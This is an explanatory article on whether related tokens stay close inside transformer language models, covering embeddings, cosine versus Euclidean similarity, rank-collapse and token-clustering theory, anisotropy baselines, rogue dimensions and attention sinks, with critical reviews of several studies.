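# Whether related tokens stay close through the layers of a transformer, and how to test it

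## What does it mean for two tokens to be close inside a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and changes them layer by layer until they can be used to predict a word. Do related words, such as "Paris" and "London" or "the" and "of", have vectors that are close together, and do they stay close from the first layer to the last? The answer depends on which vectors we compare and what we mean by "close".

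### One sentence on its way through a model

A program called a tokeniser first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. *LLM Basics*, an introductory online post, shows how "The cat went up the stairs." is cut up for OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The sentence becomes seven tokens, numbered 20, 4758, 439, 62, 5, 16745 and 4, the last of which is the full stop. Each word's token includes the space before it. " The" (20) and " the" (5) are separate entries in the vocabulary, and their numbers don't indicate that they are the same word. The tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces, so " Pickle" might become " P" and "ickle".

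The model then looks up each number in a table called the embedding matrix, which for OPT-125m has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers. The row for a token is its embedding. It starts out random and training adjusts it. After training, the token has the same embedding in every sentence.

Embeddings carry no information about word order, so the model needs another source for it. As ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* explains, GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding. Meta's LLaMA models leave the embedding unchanged and instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on position. As a result, the same token at two positions enters the first layer as two different vectors in GPT-2 but as the same vector in LLaMA.

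Now come the layers, a dozen in the smallest models and far more in large ones. Each has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions: it computes a weight for each position it can draw on and adds up a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes a new vector, and the model adds it to the old one:

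h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state h(l) is the vector at one position after l layers, and h(0) is the embedding plus the position vector, if there is one. Each layer adds its attention output to this vector, then computes the MLP output from the result and adds that too. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. The last hidden state is therefore h(0) plus the attention and MLP outputs of every layer. The embedding remains a term in this sum, although later terms can outweigh it or cancel it.

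In GPT-2 and LLaMA, a normalisation step comes before each attention and MLP part. GPT-2's version takes a copy of the vector, subtracts the average of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned weight and offset to each coordinate. LLaMA's version skips the subtraction. Either way the length of the vector is gone from the copy, while the residual stream itself keeps its length. (The original transformer of 2017 normalised after each addition, and so does BERT, which comes up below.)

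After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and then applies the output step, called the unembedding. This step uses a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary and takes the dot product of the hidden state with every row. The dot products are scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities for the next token. Some models reuse the embedding matrix here, in which case the embeddings are called "tied", while others learn a second matrix.

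GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA are decoder models, in which attention covers only the current position and the positions to its left. The hidden state at "cat" in "The cat sat" therefore depends only on "The cat". BERT and its retrained version, RoBERTa, are encoder models. Their attention covers the whole text, and they are trained to fill in hidden words. At "bank" in "the bank of the river", an encoder can use "river" but a decoder cannot. So if two senses of a word look alike in GPT-2 and different in BERT, this may be because the distinguishing word comes later in the sentence. Decoders are also trained to predict the next token, which separately affects their late layers.

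### Three senses of "close"

The most familiar measure is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). One can also rank a vector's nearest neighbours and ignore how close each one is.

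These measures can give conflicting results even for three two-dimensional vectors, such as A = (2, 1), B = (6, 3) and C = (1, 2).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Rank by Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.47 | 1.00 | A is B's nearest neighbour, B is only A's second |
| A and C | 1.41 | 0.80 | each is the other's nearest neighbour |
| B and C | 5.10 | 0.80 | each is the other's second |

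A is closest to C by distance but closest to B by cosine, since B is A made three times longer. Rank by distance need not be mutual, because A is B's nearest neighbor while A's nearest neighbor is C. Rank also depends on the other vectors in the set. Adding a fourth vector right next to B would lower A's rank among B's neighbors, even though A hasn't moved.

*LLM Basics* recommends thinking of token vectors as directions with a size attached, because the output step uses dot products and normalisation removes length before attention and the MLP. That seems right but incomplete. A dot product still grows with length, so a token with a long row in the unembedding matrix can score highest over a wider range of hidden-state directions than one with a short row. Also, no part of the network takes the plain cosine between two tokens' hidden states, since attention compares them only after learned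 transformations. Closeness between hidden states is a measure chosen by researchers, and it can be a good or bad guide to what the model can tell apart.

A more practical problem with Euclidean distance is that, in the middle layers, it can place the first token of a text far from all the others, including later occurrences of the same word. An ICLR Blogposts article measured the lengths of hidden states in GPT-2 and LLaMA and found that the vector at the first position is far longer than the rest in these layers. In LLaMA, this happens for the vast majority of tokens in the vocabulary when they come first.

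Ranking tokens by closeness avoids these problems of scale, but every token has a nearest neighbour, even if no related token is nearby. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber et al., 2025) lists nearest neighbours from the embeddings of GPT-2 medium, and those for the fragment "oit" include "mathemat", "yip" and "FontSize". Cosine similarity does measure how close two tokens are, but a value of 0.6 means little in a layer where random pairs of tokens also reach 0.6. Such high similarity between random pairs is called anisotropy.

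### Three comparisons that are easy to mix up

The claim that related tokens stay close in a transformer could be about the same word in different contexts, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. It could also be about different words with related meanings, such as "Paris" and "London", or about words of one grammatical class. The usual example of such a class is function words, a small closed set that includes articles, prepositions and conjunctions.

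Two occurrences of the same token have the same embedding, so, ignoring position vectors, their cosine similarity is exactly 1 before the first layer, and the layers can only keep it there or lower it. Related tokens such as "Paris" and "London" start with whatever similarity training gave them, and the layers can raise or lower it. Occurrences of one word can therefore drift apart while related words move closer together. Both would happen if the hidden states came to depend more on the topic of the sentence and less on the particular word.

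A high average cosine among one word's occurrences also doesn't show how close that word is to related words. If the occurrences of "Paris" have an average cosine of 0.6 with each other in some layer, their average cosine with occurrences of "London" might be 0.55 or 0.1. The two cases would look completely different on a map.

Grammatical class is another kind of similarity. A model that grouped words only by grammar would put "Paris" near "London", but also near "Tuesday". "The" and "of" share almost no meaning and are not interchangeable in a sentence. If they turn out to be close, the reason is more likely to be something like their frequency or grammatical role than shared meaning.

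Words with related meanings can be opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", which are both about temperature. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) recalls an old finding about word vectors, that antonyms often have high cosine similarity and land in the same cluster. Closeness of this kind shows that two words share a subject, but not that they mean the same thing.

### Which tokens are neighbours before the first layer

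Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the token embeddings in RoBERTa-base hold meaning or are just placeholders, with attention and the MLPs supplying everything else. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the model's 50,265 embeddings into 200 clusters, then went through the clusters by hand. They discounted 74, mostly collections of word fragments and symbols or tiny clusters for a single word. Of the remaining 126, they list 67 as the clearer cases of shared meaning, including clusters for countries, cities, body parts, family relations, clothing and smells. Many of the others contain only words that share a form, such as capitalised words, adjectives, or words ending in "-ing" or "-ed".

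By the authors' reading, a little over half of the clusters are based on meaning. But capitalisation and leading spaces also affect which tokens group together in the clusters they count as semantic. "Michael", "John" and "Robert" are at the centre of two different clusters, once with a leading space and once without. Capitalised "Chocolate" is grouped with "Blue" and "Green", while lower-case "chocolate" is grouped with "orange" and "purple". Function words are also split. "The", "And", "It", "But" and "That", all capitalised and without a leading space, are at the centre of one cluster, while "within", "throughout" and "alongside" are in another.

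The neighbour lists that Lee and colleagues took from GPT-2 medium are similarly mixed. The neighbours of "Nissan" include Mazda, Hyundai and Toyota. Those of "police" include its capitalised form, "cops", "Officers" and "NYPD". The neighbours of "Z" include "ze", "zag" and "zipper", which share only a letter with it. Lee and colleagues also give a measure that partly separates these cases. They take a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and count how many independent directions are needed to explain 95% of the variation among them. The count averages 605 for random vectors, and is 599 for "Nissan", 577 for "police" and 616 for "Z". Tokens below the random figure tend to have neighbours that make sense, and tokens above it tend not to. However, "Pharma" is at 613 even though its neighbours include "Pharmaceutical", "Drug" and "Doctors", and the published list covers only fourteen tokens.

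Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings in dozens of open models and found that in many of them almost every pair is close to a right angle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean similarity plus two standard deviations is 0.055. Related tokens form a thin tail above that. Much of the tail consists of variants like "cat", "Cat" and "cats", grouped around a central token that is often the nearest neighbour of ten or more others. Pairs like "cat" and "dog" are less similar. Guha suggests that both lean towards a common direction, something like "animal", rather than towards each other, but calls this idea speculative.

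The same survey shows why cosines are hard to compare across models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mean plus two standard deviations is 0.28, so a cosine of 0.25 is unremarkable there but would be exceptional in Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all the models with such wide distributions have tied embeddings, though Guha points out that tying does not fully explain the difference in width.

I do not think Guha's result conflicts with the RoBERTa clusters.

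The nearest neighbours of "cat" can be its own variants, with "dog" a few ranks further down, and a cluster of 200 tokens has room for both. The number of clusters also matters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) divided the output embeddings of OLMoE, an open model, into different numbers of clusters. Its example from 10 clusters is a group of word stems, and its example from 100 is a group of fragments in capitals. At 5,000, there are clusters for bees and for ghosts, devils and vampires. These are selected examples, but they suggest that large clusters group tokens mostly by form and that meaning plays a bigger part in small ones.

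Much of the closeness that seems to come from shared spelling also reflects shared meaning, because the model receives only a token's number, never its letters. Tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" can therefore end up close only through the way people use them. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, tested this by giving every token in the vocabulary of a small GPT-2-style model an exact duplicate and choosing between the two at random each time the token came up in training. The duplicates started with unrelated random embeddings and finished with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. Real variants, such as "now" and "Now" or a singular and its plural, reached only about 0.4 in the ordinary model, and merging them made the model's predictions worse. So variants are close because their uses overlap, but less close than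 exact duplicates because their uses also differ.

The embeddings still contain some information about letters. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* describes 26 simple classifiers, one per letter, that use a token's embedding in GPT-J, an open decoder model, to detect whether the token contains that letter. This fits the neighbours of "Z" better than any explanation based on meaning.

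*Context Staircase* (2026) suggests that semantic neighbours come from the training text. It recorded which tokens follow each token in a corpus of 36 billion tokens and plotted these statistics without using a network. Colours, family roles and countries already showed semantic structure in the plot. A model that learns which tokens follow which would pick up much of this grouping.

Embeddings do not have to start out this way. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes language models whose embeddings come from images of the tokens' text and stay frozen during training. These embeddings cluster by token length. Any grouping by meaning in such a model has to come from the layers.

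## Does the architecture itself pull tokens together?

Many related tokens are neighbours before the first layer. Whether they stay neighbours depends on what each layer adds to their vectors. Take two positions, i and j, and let u stand for everything a layer adds at a position, the attention output plus the MLP output. Subtracting the update at j from the update at i gives:

h_i(l+1) − h_j(l+1) = [h_i(l) − h_j(l)] + [u_i(l) − u_j(l)]

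So a layer changes the difference between two tokens only by the difference between the vectors it adds to them. If it adds the same vector to both, the distance between them stays the same, however long that vector is.

### Why a rising cosine need not mean that tokens converge

Adding the same vector to two hidden states can raise their cosine similarity without changing the distance between them. Suppose the two states have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, which puts them 1.18 apart. A layer then adds the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both states, to each. Their dot product rises from 0.3 to 9.3 and the length of each rises from 1 to √10, so the new cosine is 9.3/10 = 0.93. The distance is still 1.18, but someone who tracked only the cosine would think the two tokens had almost merged.

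The next normalisation step makes this more than a quirk of measurement. Rescaled to length 1, the two vectors are only 0.37 apart. GPT-2 and LLaMA rescale a copy, so their attention and MLP parts work with two tokens that look alike, while the residual stream keeps the full difference. A later layer could restore the old cosine by adding the opposite of the shared vector. BERT rescales the running vector itself, and there the tokens really do end up closer together, unless the learned weights of the normalisation stretch them apart again. (Researchers can also remove a shared vector after the fact by mean-centring, which means subtracting the layer's average vector from every hidden state.)

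### Why attention tends to contract a set of tokens

The weights in attention's mix are positive and add up to 1, so the mix is a weighted average of the tokens' vectors after multiplication by a learned matrix, the value matrix. A weighted average can never lie outside the region enclosed by the points it averages. Without the value matrix, if every token moved to its own average, the set of tokens could not spread out and would usually shrink.

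For example, two tokens at 0 and 10 on a line can converge quickly. If each moves to an average that weights its own position 0.7 and the other's 0.3, they move to 3 and 7, then to 4.2 and 5.8, so each step leaves 40% of the gap. With equal weights, they would merge in one step.

A transformer adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it, which changes the result. If we again start with two vectors with cosine 0.3 and add to each its weighted average, using the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the cosine rises to 0.58, but the distance also rises, from 1.18 to 1.66. The vectors point in more similar directions but are farther apart because both the part they share and the part that separates them grew, and the shared part grew by a larger factor.

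The value matrix can also turn attraction into repulsion. If it reversed every vector, the same step would leave the two tokens pointing in exactly opposite directions. Real value matrices usually differ between layers and between attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer), and each can pull tokens together along some directions and push them apart along others. The MLP can also push two tokens apart, because it computes a separate output for each. So averaging tends to pull tokens together, but how much they converge depends on the learned weights.

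### What happens with attention alone

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) analyzes networks made only of attention layers, without MLPs or skip connections (the "h(l) +" in the residual update). As layers are added, the network's output, written as a matrix with one row per token, converges to a matrix whose rows are all identical. Such a matrix has rank one, so the effect is called "rank collapse".

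To measure how far a layer is from collapse, they subtract from every row the one vector that fits all the rows best. Call the size of what remains r. After L layers of pure attention, r is at most

C^((3^L − 1)/2) × r(0)^(3^L)

where r(0) is the starting value and C depends on the size of the weights, the number of heads and the width of the vectors that attention compares. If C is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. Collapse is this fast because it feeds itself. Attention weights come from comparing tokens, so the more alike the tokens are, the more alike their weights become, and the next average mixes them even more thoroughly. The proof guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and starting differences, though Dong and colleagues saw it well outside those limits.

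Skip connections let information bypass attention. With them, the output is a sum over many paths, each of which passes through one head or skips ahead at every layer. One path skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged. Collapse is then no longer inevitable, but the paper proves only that there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which r does not shrink. In the simplest example, the value weights are zero, so attention adds nothing. The paper leaves open how much difference between tokens remains under typical weights.

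MLPs can slow collapse by stretching small differences between token vectors. In the paper's analysis, layer normalisation doesn't help, because rescaling can't make identical token vectors different again.

They also tested three real models of the BERT generation: BERT, XLNet and ALBERT, a compact BERT variant that reuses one layer's weights at every layer. On 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies, all three collapsed rapidly without skip connections, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs did not seem to help. They warn against concluding much from this, because removing the skip connections gives the MLPs inputs quite unlike their training inputs. A model trained without skip connections might do better.

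### Tokens as particles on a sphere

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that is closer to a real transformer, because tokens move from their current positions instead of jumping to an average. Normalisation fixes every vector at length 1, so each token is a point on a sphere. The model treats the layers as continuous time, during which each token drifts towards a weighted average of all the tokens. Token j's weight in token i's average is proportional to e^(β cos(i, j)), where β sets how selective attention is. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and at large β a token is influenced almost entirely by those already close to it.

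The main tool is a quantity they call the interaction energy. For n tokens it is

E = (1 / 2βn²) × the sum of e^(β cos(i, j)) over all i and j

and it never falls as the particles move. It is highest when all tokens sit at one point and lowest when they are spread evenly over the sphere. With two tokens and β = 1, for example, E is 0.77 if they point in opposite directions, 0.93 at a right angle and 1.36 if they coincide.

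In three or more dimensions, at any β, almost every starting arrangement of tokens collapses to a single point in the long run. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and the tokens start at random, they approach that point exponentially fast. This holds for any query and key matrices (the learned matrices that determine the attention weights), as long as the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged.

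Real models have a few dozen layers and never reach the long-run limit, so what happens before it matters more for them. In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge pair by pair over a much longer time. Geshkovski and colleagues call these intermediate clusters metastable, meaning long-lived but temporary. They observed this stage numerically but could not yet explain it by theory. The guaranteed speed of the final collapse drops exponentially as β grows, so with selective attention, a model of ordinary depth may only ever show the temporary clusters.

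These results come from a greatly simplified model with one attention head, no MLP and the same weights in every layer. In most of the results, the query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged. The value matrix matters most, since one that reverses vectors makes the energy fall instead of rise. Every token also attends to every other, as in an encoder. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends the clustering result to decoder-style attention and again finds several clusters that last a very long time. Tokens can also end up at several points instead of one, as in the earlier paper *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), where they gather at the corners of a many-sided solid.

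These theories take the weights as given, but real weights come from training. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, trained the MLP weights but kept attention fixed. Their model penalises large weights, so the best strategy is to let attention cluster the tokens, leave them clustered through the middle layers, and use larger MLP weights only near the end, where they affect the output. The tokens can then leave the cluster in the last layers. Even one step of training produces some of this escape. The setup still differs considerably from language modelling, because attention isn't trained and the example training goal is to predict which words occur, without their order.

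### Do real models form clusters?

Geshkovski and colleagues test one trained model, ALBERT XLarge, on a single Wikipedia paragraph. The cosine similarities between its tokens concentrate near 1 over 24 layers, and more so if the model runs for 48. ALBERT suits the theory unusually well because it uses the same weights in every layer.

*Part 1* of a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, covered four sizes of GPT-2 (12 to 48 layers), two sizes each of BERT and ALBERT, and versions of GPT-2 large and ALBERT base with random weights. It used eight texts, including two unrelated sentences of about 23 tokens in total, a Wikipedia passage on Charlotte Brontë, part of the Iliad, Python code and a page of Camus in French. The longest had about 512 tokens. A string of repeated full stops served as a control. At every layer, *Part 1* rescaled the hidden states to length 1 and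 measured the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9.

| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | trained | up to 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | trained | 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large | random | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT base, 12 passes | trained | about 0 |
| ALBERT base, up to 48 passes | trained | reaches about 1 |
| ALBERT base | random | 1 by about the third pass |
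| ALBERT XLarge, up to 48 passes | trained | below 0.30 |

A high share could mean one big clump or several tight groups. The paper uses HDBSCAN to find groups. This algorithm looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and can leave a token unassigned. With cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) and a minimum cluster size of 2, it found about 50 clusters in the trained models, which together contained roughly half of the tokens.

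Those figures are less impressive than they sound. Fifty clusters that hold half of a 450-token text average four or five members each. With a minimum cluster size of 2, any two tokens that are closer to each other than to the tokens around them can count as a cluster, and ordinary text is full of repeated commas and articles that start with identical embeddings. The share of clustered tokens also barely distinguishes trained from random weights. In GPT-2 large, the trained value falls within the range for random weights. Training instead affects the size and spacing of the clusters, as random weights produced fewer, larger and tighter ones.

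The clusters also don't last very long. In trained ALBERT base, on the Wikipedia passage over 48 passes, about 287 clusters lasted around 5 layers on average, and the longest lasted about 27. Clusters in adjacent layers could count as the same one if they shared as little as 10% of their combined members, so the groups may have been even less stable than these numbers suggest.

*Part 1* also tested the theory's most specific prediction, that the energy never falls. For every combination of trained model, text and β, the energy fell by more than 0.1% in at least one layer, although it rose over the full depth. When the energy falls, at least some tokens have moved apart, which cannot happen in the simplified model. *Part 1* suggests that the cause is value matrices that repel or rotate tokens. MLPs, which the theory leaves out, could also be responsible. In trained GPT-2 large, tokens on average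 moved apart through most of the layers and closer again only near the end, roughly the reverse of the order that Isobe and colleagues derive.

If attention causes the clusters, tokens should attend mostly within their own group. The paper tests this with a number that is near 0 when attention splits the tokens into separate groups and higher when it mixes them all. It was near 0 for GPT-2 large with both trained and random weights, because the rule that tokens can't attend to later ones produces low values by itself. The paper's claim about GPT-2 was withdrawn for this reason. ALBERT has no such rule, so its result is more informative. With random weights, every head mixed all tokens (about 0.97), while some heads in the trained model kept groups apart.

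### Does training resist collapse?

The authors conclude from the comparison with random weights that the architecture makes tokens collapse by default and that training produces weights that counteract this. Their best evidence is ALBERT base, whose tokens merge within about three passes when its weights are random. With trained weights, the tokens stay apart for the 12 passes the model was trained for, but merge by about pass 24 if it keeps running. This is what we would expect if training kept the tokens apart only for as long as the model needed them apart. ALBERT also normalises the running vector itself, as BERT does, so high cosines in ALBERT do mean that the tokens have come close.

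The case for GPT-2 is weaker. Its cosines were computed without first subtracting the average vector, so the shared-update example applies directly. Random weights tend to make attention nearly uniform, as the paper notes for ALBERT. If that also happens in GPT-2 large, each layer adds similar vectors to most positions, and the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.9 climbs to 0.75 even though every token keeps what distinguishes it. Training may then have reduced a shared component instead of preventing tokens from merging. The raw cosines are consistent with both explanations.

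GPT-2 small is an awkward case for the claim, because after training it has more near-identical pairs than GPT-2 large has with random weights. The experiments didn't include a GPT-2 small with random weights, so they can't show whether training raised or lowered its figure. The paper also reports a second sign of collapse in this model, an "effective rank" of about 1.6, which estimates how many independent directions the hidden states use. But this was computed without centring the vectors or scaling them to equal length, so both a shared component and the very long vector at GPT-2's first position would lower it.

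Falling energy doesn't clearly show that a model has been trained, either. The introduction to *Part 1* describes the energy in random models as generally rising without interruption, but in the detailed results, it fell on most texts in GPT-2 large with random weights. Only ALBERT with random weights behaved as the theory predicts, and only at low β.

The LessWrong post also claims to refute a theorem that Geshkovski and colleagues quote from other mathematicians, because ALBERT XLarge has more dimensions than ALBERT base yet collapses more slowly. The theorem is only that collapse happens in three or more dimensions, so it doesn't predict which of two models collapses first. The post instead proposes that the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix sets the speed. This fits the models compared in the post, but it remains a hypothesis because those models also differ in depth, width and training.

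None of this work has gone through peer review, and eight texts is a small sample. Still, the weaker claim that trained models avoid total collapse is hard to doubt, because a model whose hidden states were all identical would have to predict the same next word at every position, and training penalises that heavily. For this subject, it is more useful to ask which tokens end up together.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the grouped tokens are related in meaning. *Part 1* describes its stable groups as "predominantly semantic", but it did not compare the meanings of the words. It linked each token to its nearest neighbour, looked for closed loops, and called a loop semantic if its members were different strings and a duplicate if they were the same string. A loop of "Emily" and a comma would therefore count as semantic, as would a loop of "Emily" and "Charlotte".

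## How can closeness be measured when all tokens look alike?

In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words have a cosine similarity of almost 1. "Paris" and "London" can't score much higher, so their high raw cosine is weak evidence that they are close because they are related. Researchers either compare the value with that of random pairs or correct the vectors before taking the cosine. Either adjustment can reverse a result or remove a real effect.

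### The random-pair baseline

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the problem in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo (an older model that is not a transformer). The baseline for a layer l is the average cosine between randomly sampled words from different contexts:

baseline(l) = average of cos(h_x(l), h_y(l)) over random word occurrences x and y

This average is also the usual measure of anisotropy. It would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. Ethayarajh subtracts this baseline from any similarity measured in the same layer, such as a word's self-similarity across contexts. A cosine of 0.95 indicates nearly identical vectors if random pairs average 0, but vectors less alike than the average random pair if that average is 0.99.

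The baseline also depends on the text. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used 128-token passages from Wikipedia, and their GPT-2 values fall from 0.61 in layer 2 to 0.46 in layer 8 before rising to 0.885 in layer 12. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, also found lower averages than earlier work. They attributed the difference to sampling noise, since Ethayarajh drew only 1,000 samples and they drew 250,000 pairs. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts and in how words were sampled seem more likely, which is a good reason to take the baseline from the same texts as the pairs under study.

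An example from *TextNCA* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. It uses a small language model and the 15-token prompt "Paris is the capital of France and Berlin is the capital of Germany today." The model uses attention but is not a standard transformer. Each of its three stages applies one set of weights four times, and a learned gate mixes the old vector with the new one instead of adding them.

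| Cosine similarity | Embedding | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Paris and France | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Berlin and Germany | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Median pair in the prompt | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Paris and France, minus the median | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Berlin and Germany, minus the median | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The raw cosine between Paris and France rises, but the median pair's rises by more, so the margin of Paris and France over it almost halves. Their raw cosine was even higher at the start of the third stage, at 0.73. The paper describes the cosines of related pairs as rising across the stages, though it also advises readers to compare each pair with the random pairs at the same step. These figures come from a single sentence, and the median is based on only 105 pairs of tokens that all share a context.

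Subtraction has a flaw of its own, because a margin has less room to be large when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 0.99, no pair can beat it by more than 0.01. Dividing by the room that is left corrects for this:

rescaled similarity = (cosine − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the earlier example, adding the same perpendicular vector of length 3 to two unit vectors raised their cosine from 0.3 to 0.93. It would have raised the cosine of a pair at a right angle from 0 to 0.9. The margin between the two pairs therefore drops from 0.3 to 0.03, although no distance has changed, while the rescaled similarity stays at 0.3. In the TextNCA example, the rescaled similarity falls from 0.33 to 0.25 for Paris and France but rises from 0.63 to 0.74 for Berlin and Germany. Both methods therefore show Paris and France moving apart relative to other tokens, but they disagree about Berlin and Germany.

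### When one coordinate outweighs the rest

A high baseline suggests a narrow cone, with all vectors leaning the same way in every respect. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it mostly comes from one to three coordinates, which they named rogue dimensions. Their method relies on the fact that cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The averages of these terms over random pairs add up exactly to the baseline, so each coordinate has a definite share of it. An even split across 768 coordinates would give each one 0.13%. The table below shows the actual shares for 500,000 random pairs. It includes word2vec for comparison, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 coordinates.

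| Model and layer | Baseline | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
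| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The r² columns measure how much the top coordinates affect the differences in cosine between pairs, separately from their effect on the average. A coordinate with a large, constant value raises every cosine but hardly affects which pairs are most similar, while one that varies widely around 0 can reorder the pairs without raising the average. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the old cosines that the new ones explain.

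In layer 11 of BERT, it is 0.046 after deleting one coordinate out of 768. Whether two tokens count as similar there depends almost entirely on that coordinate. GPT-2's layer 6 is much less extreme, and in the embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, deleting the top coordinate changes almost nothing. (The published tables give identical values for three and five deleted coordinates in every transformer, so the column for five may be a copying error.)

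Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In GPT-2's layer 9, deleting the three coordinates with the highest variance leaves an r² of 0.002.

The values of rogue dimensions have little to do with meaning. They tend to be unusual at full stops and at the first position of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between tokens at the first position is above 0.99, whatever the words are.

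These few coordinates could reasonably dominate a similarity measure if the model mainly relied on them. The paper tested whether it does by setting single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed across 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Zeroing a rogue dimension often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its contribution to cosine similarity.

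This ablation may understate the effect of rogue dimensions in GPT-2. It zeroes a coordinate by setting its learned weight and offset in the normalisation step to zero, but these are applied after the division by the standard deviation. The coordinate's huge value therefore still increases the standard deviation, which shrinks all the other coordinates.

### Very long first tokens in current models

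Those four models date from 2018 and 2019. In newer decoders, much of the trouble comes from the first token of a text. Its vector is far longer than the others in the middle layers because a few of its coordinates have extreme values, known as massive activations. Later tokens also direct a disproportionate share of their attention to it, even though it usually carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

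In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) connect both effects to the compression valley, a pattern in which the hidden states in the middle layers of many models seem to occupy far fewer directions than in the layers before and after. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, they found that the valley and the attention sink appear together when the first token's vector becomes extremely long. They also prove that massive activations must produce this kind of compression.

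A single long vector is enough to produce the compression valley, so the valley alone doesn't show that tokens converge halfway through the model. Suppose a text has 512 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles, so that every pair has a cosine of 0. If the first vector has length 100 and the others have length 1, the first token accounts for 95% of the total squared length. A standard way to count the directions in use is to raise e to the entropy of the tokens' shares of this total. This gives 1.6 here, compared with 512 if all the vectors had the same length.

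This may also explain an apparent conflict over where anisotropy is highest. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2023) found that anisotropy in decoders peaks in the middle layers and grows during training, while in encoders it is roughly even across layers. Timkey and van Schijndel's baselines for GPT-2 show nearly the opposite of the decoder pattern, lowest in the middle and highest at the end. But anisotropy can be measured in different ways. A measure based on how much variation lies along one direction jumps when a single token's vector becomes extremely long. The average cosine of random pairs barely changes, because it ignores length and few pairs include the first token.

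In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh (2025) separated ordinary tokens from the sink token and compared the normalised hidden states that enter attention in two decoders, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Once the sink had formed, by layer 4 in Llama and layer 2 in Mistral, the cosine between the sink and other tokens tended to rise with depth. The sink's direction hardly changed, so the other tokens were turning towards it. The similarity between ordinary tokens showed no consistent trend.

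These two findings are compatible because tokens become only slightly more similar to each other while their alignment with a common vector is weak. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.2 with the sink and have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is only 0.04.

A long first token can distort mean-centring, the most common correction. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, again with all vectors at right angles, and the first has length 100 while the rest have length 1. The mean is about 5 units long and points almost exactly along the first token. Subtracting it adds the same large component to every ordinary token, which raises their cosine with each other from 0 to 0.96, so the correction makes the tokens look alike when it was meant to do the opposite. Leaving out the first token before computing the mean avoids this.

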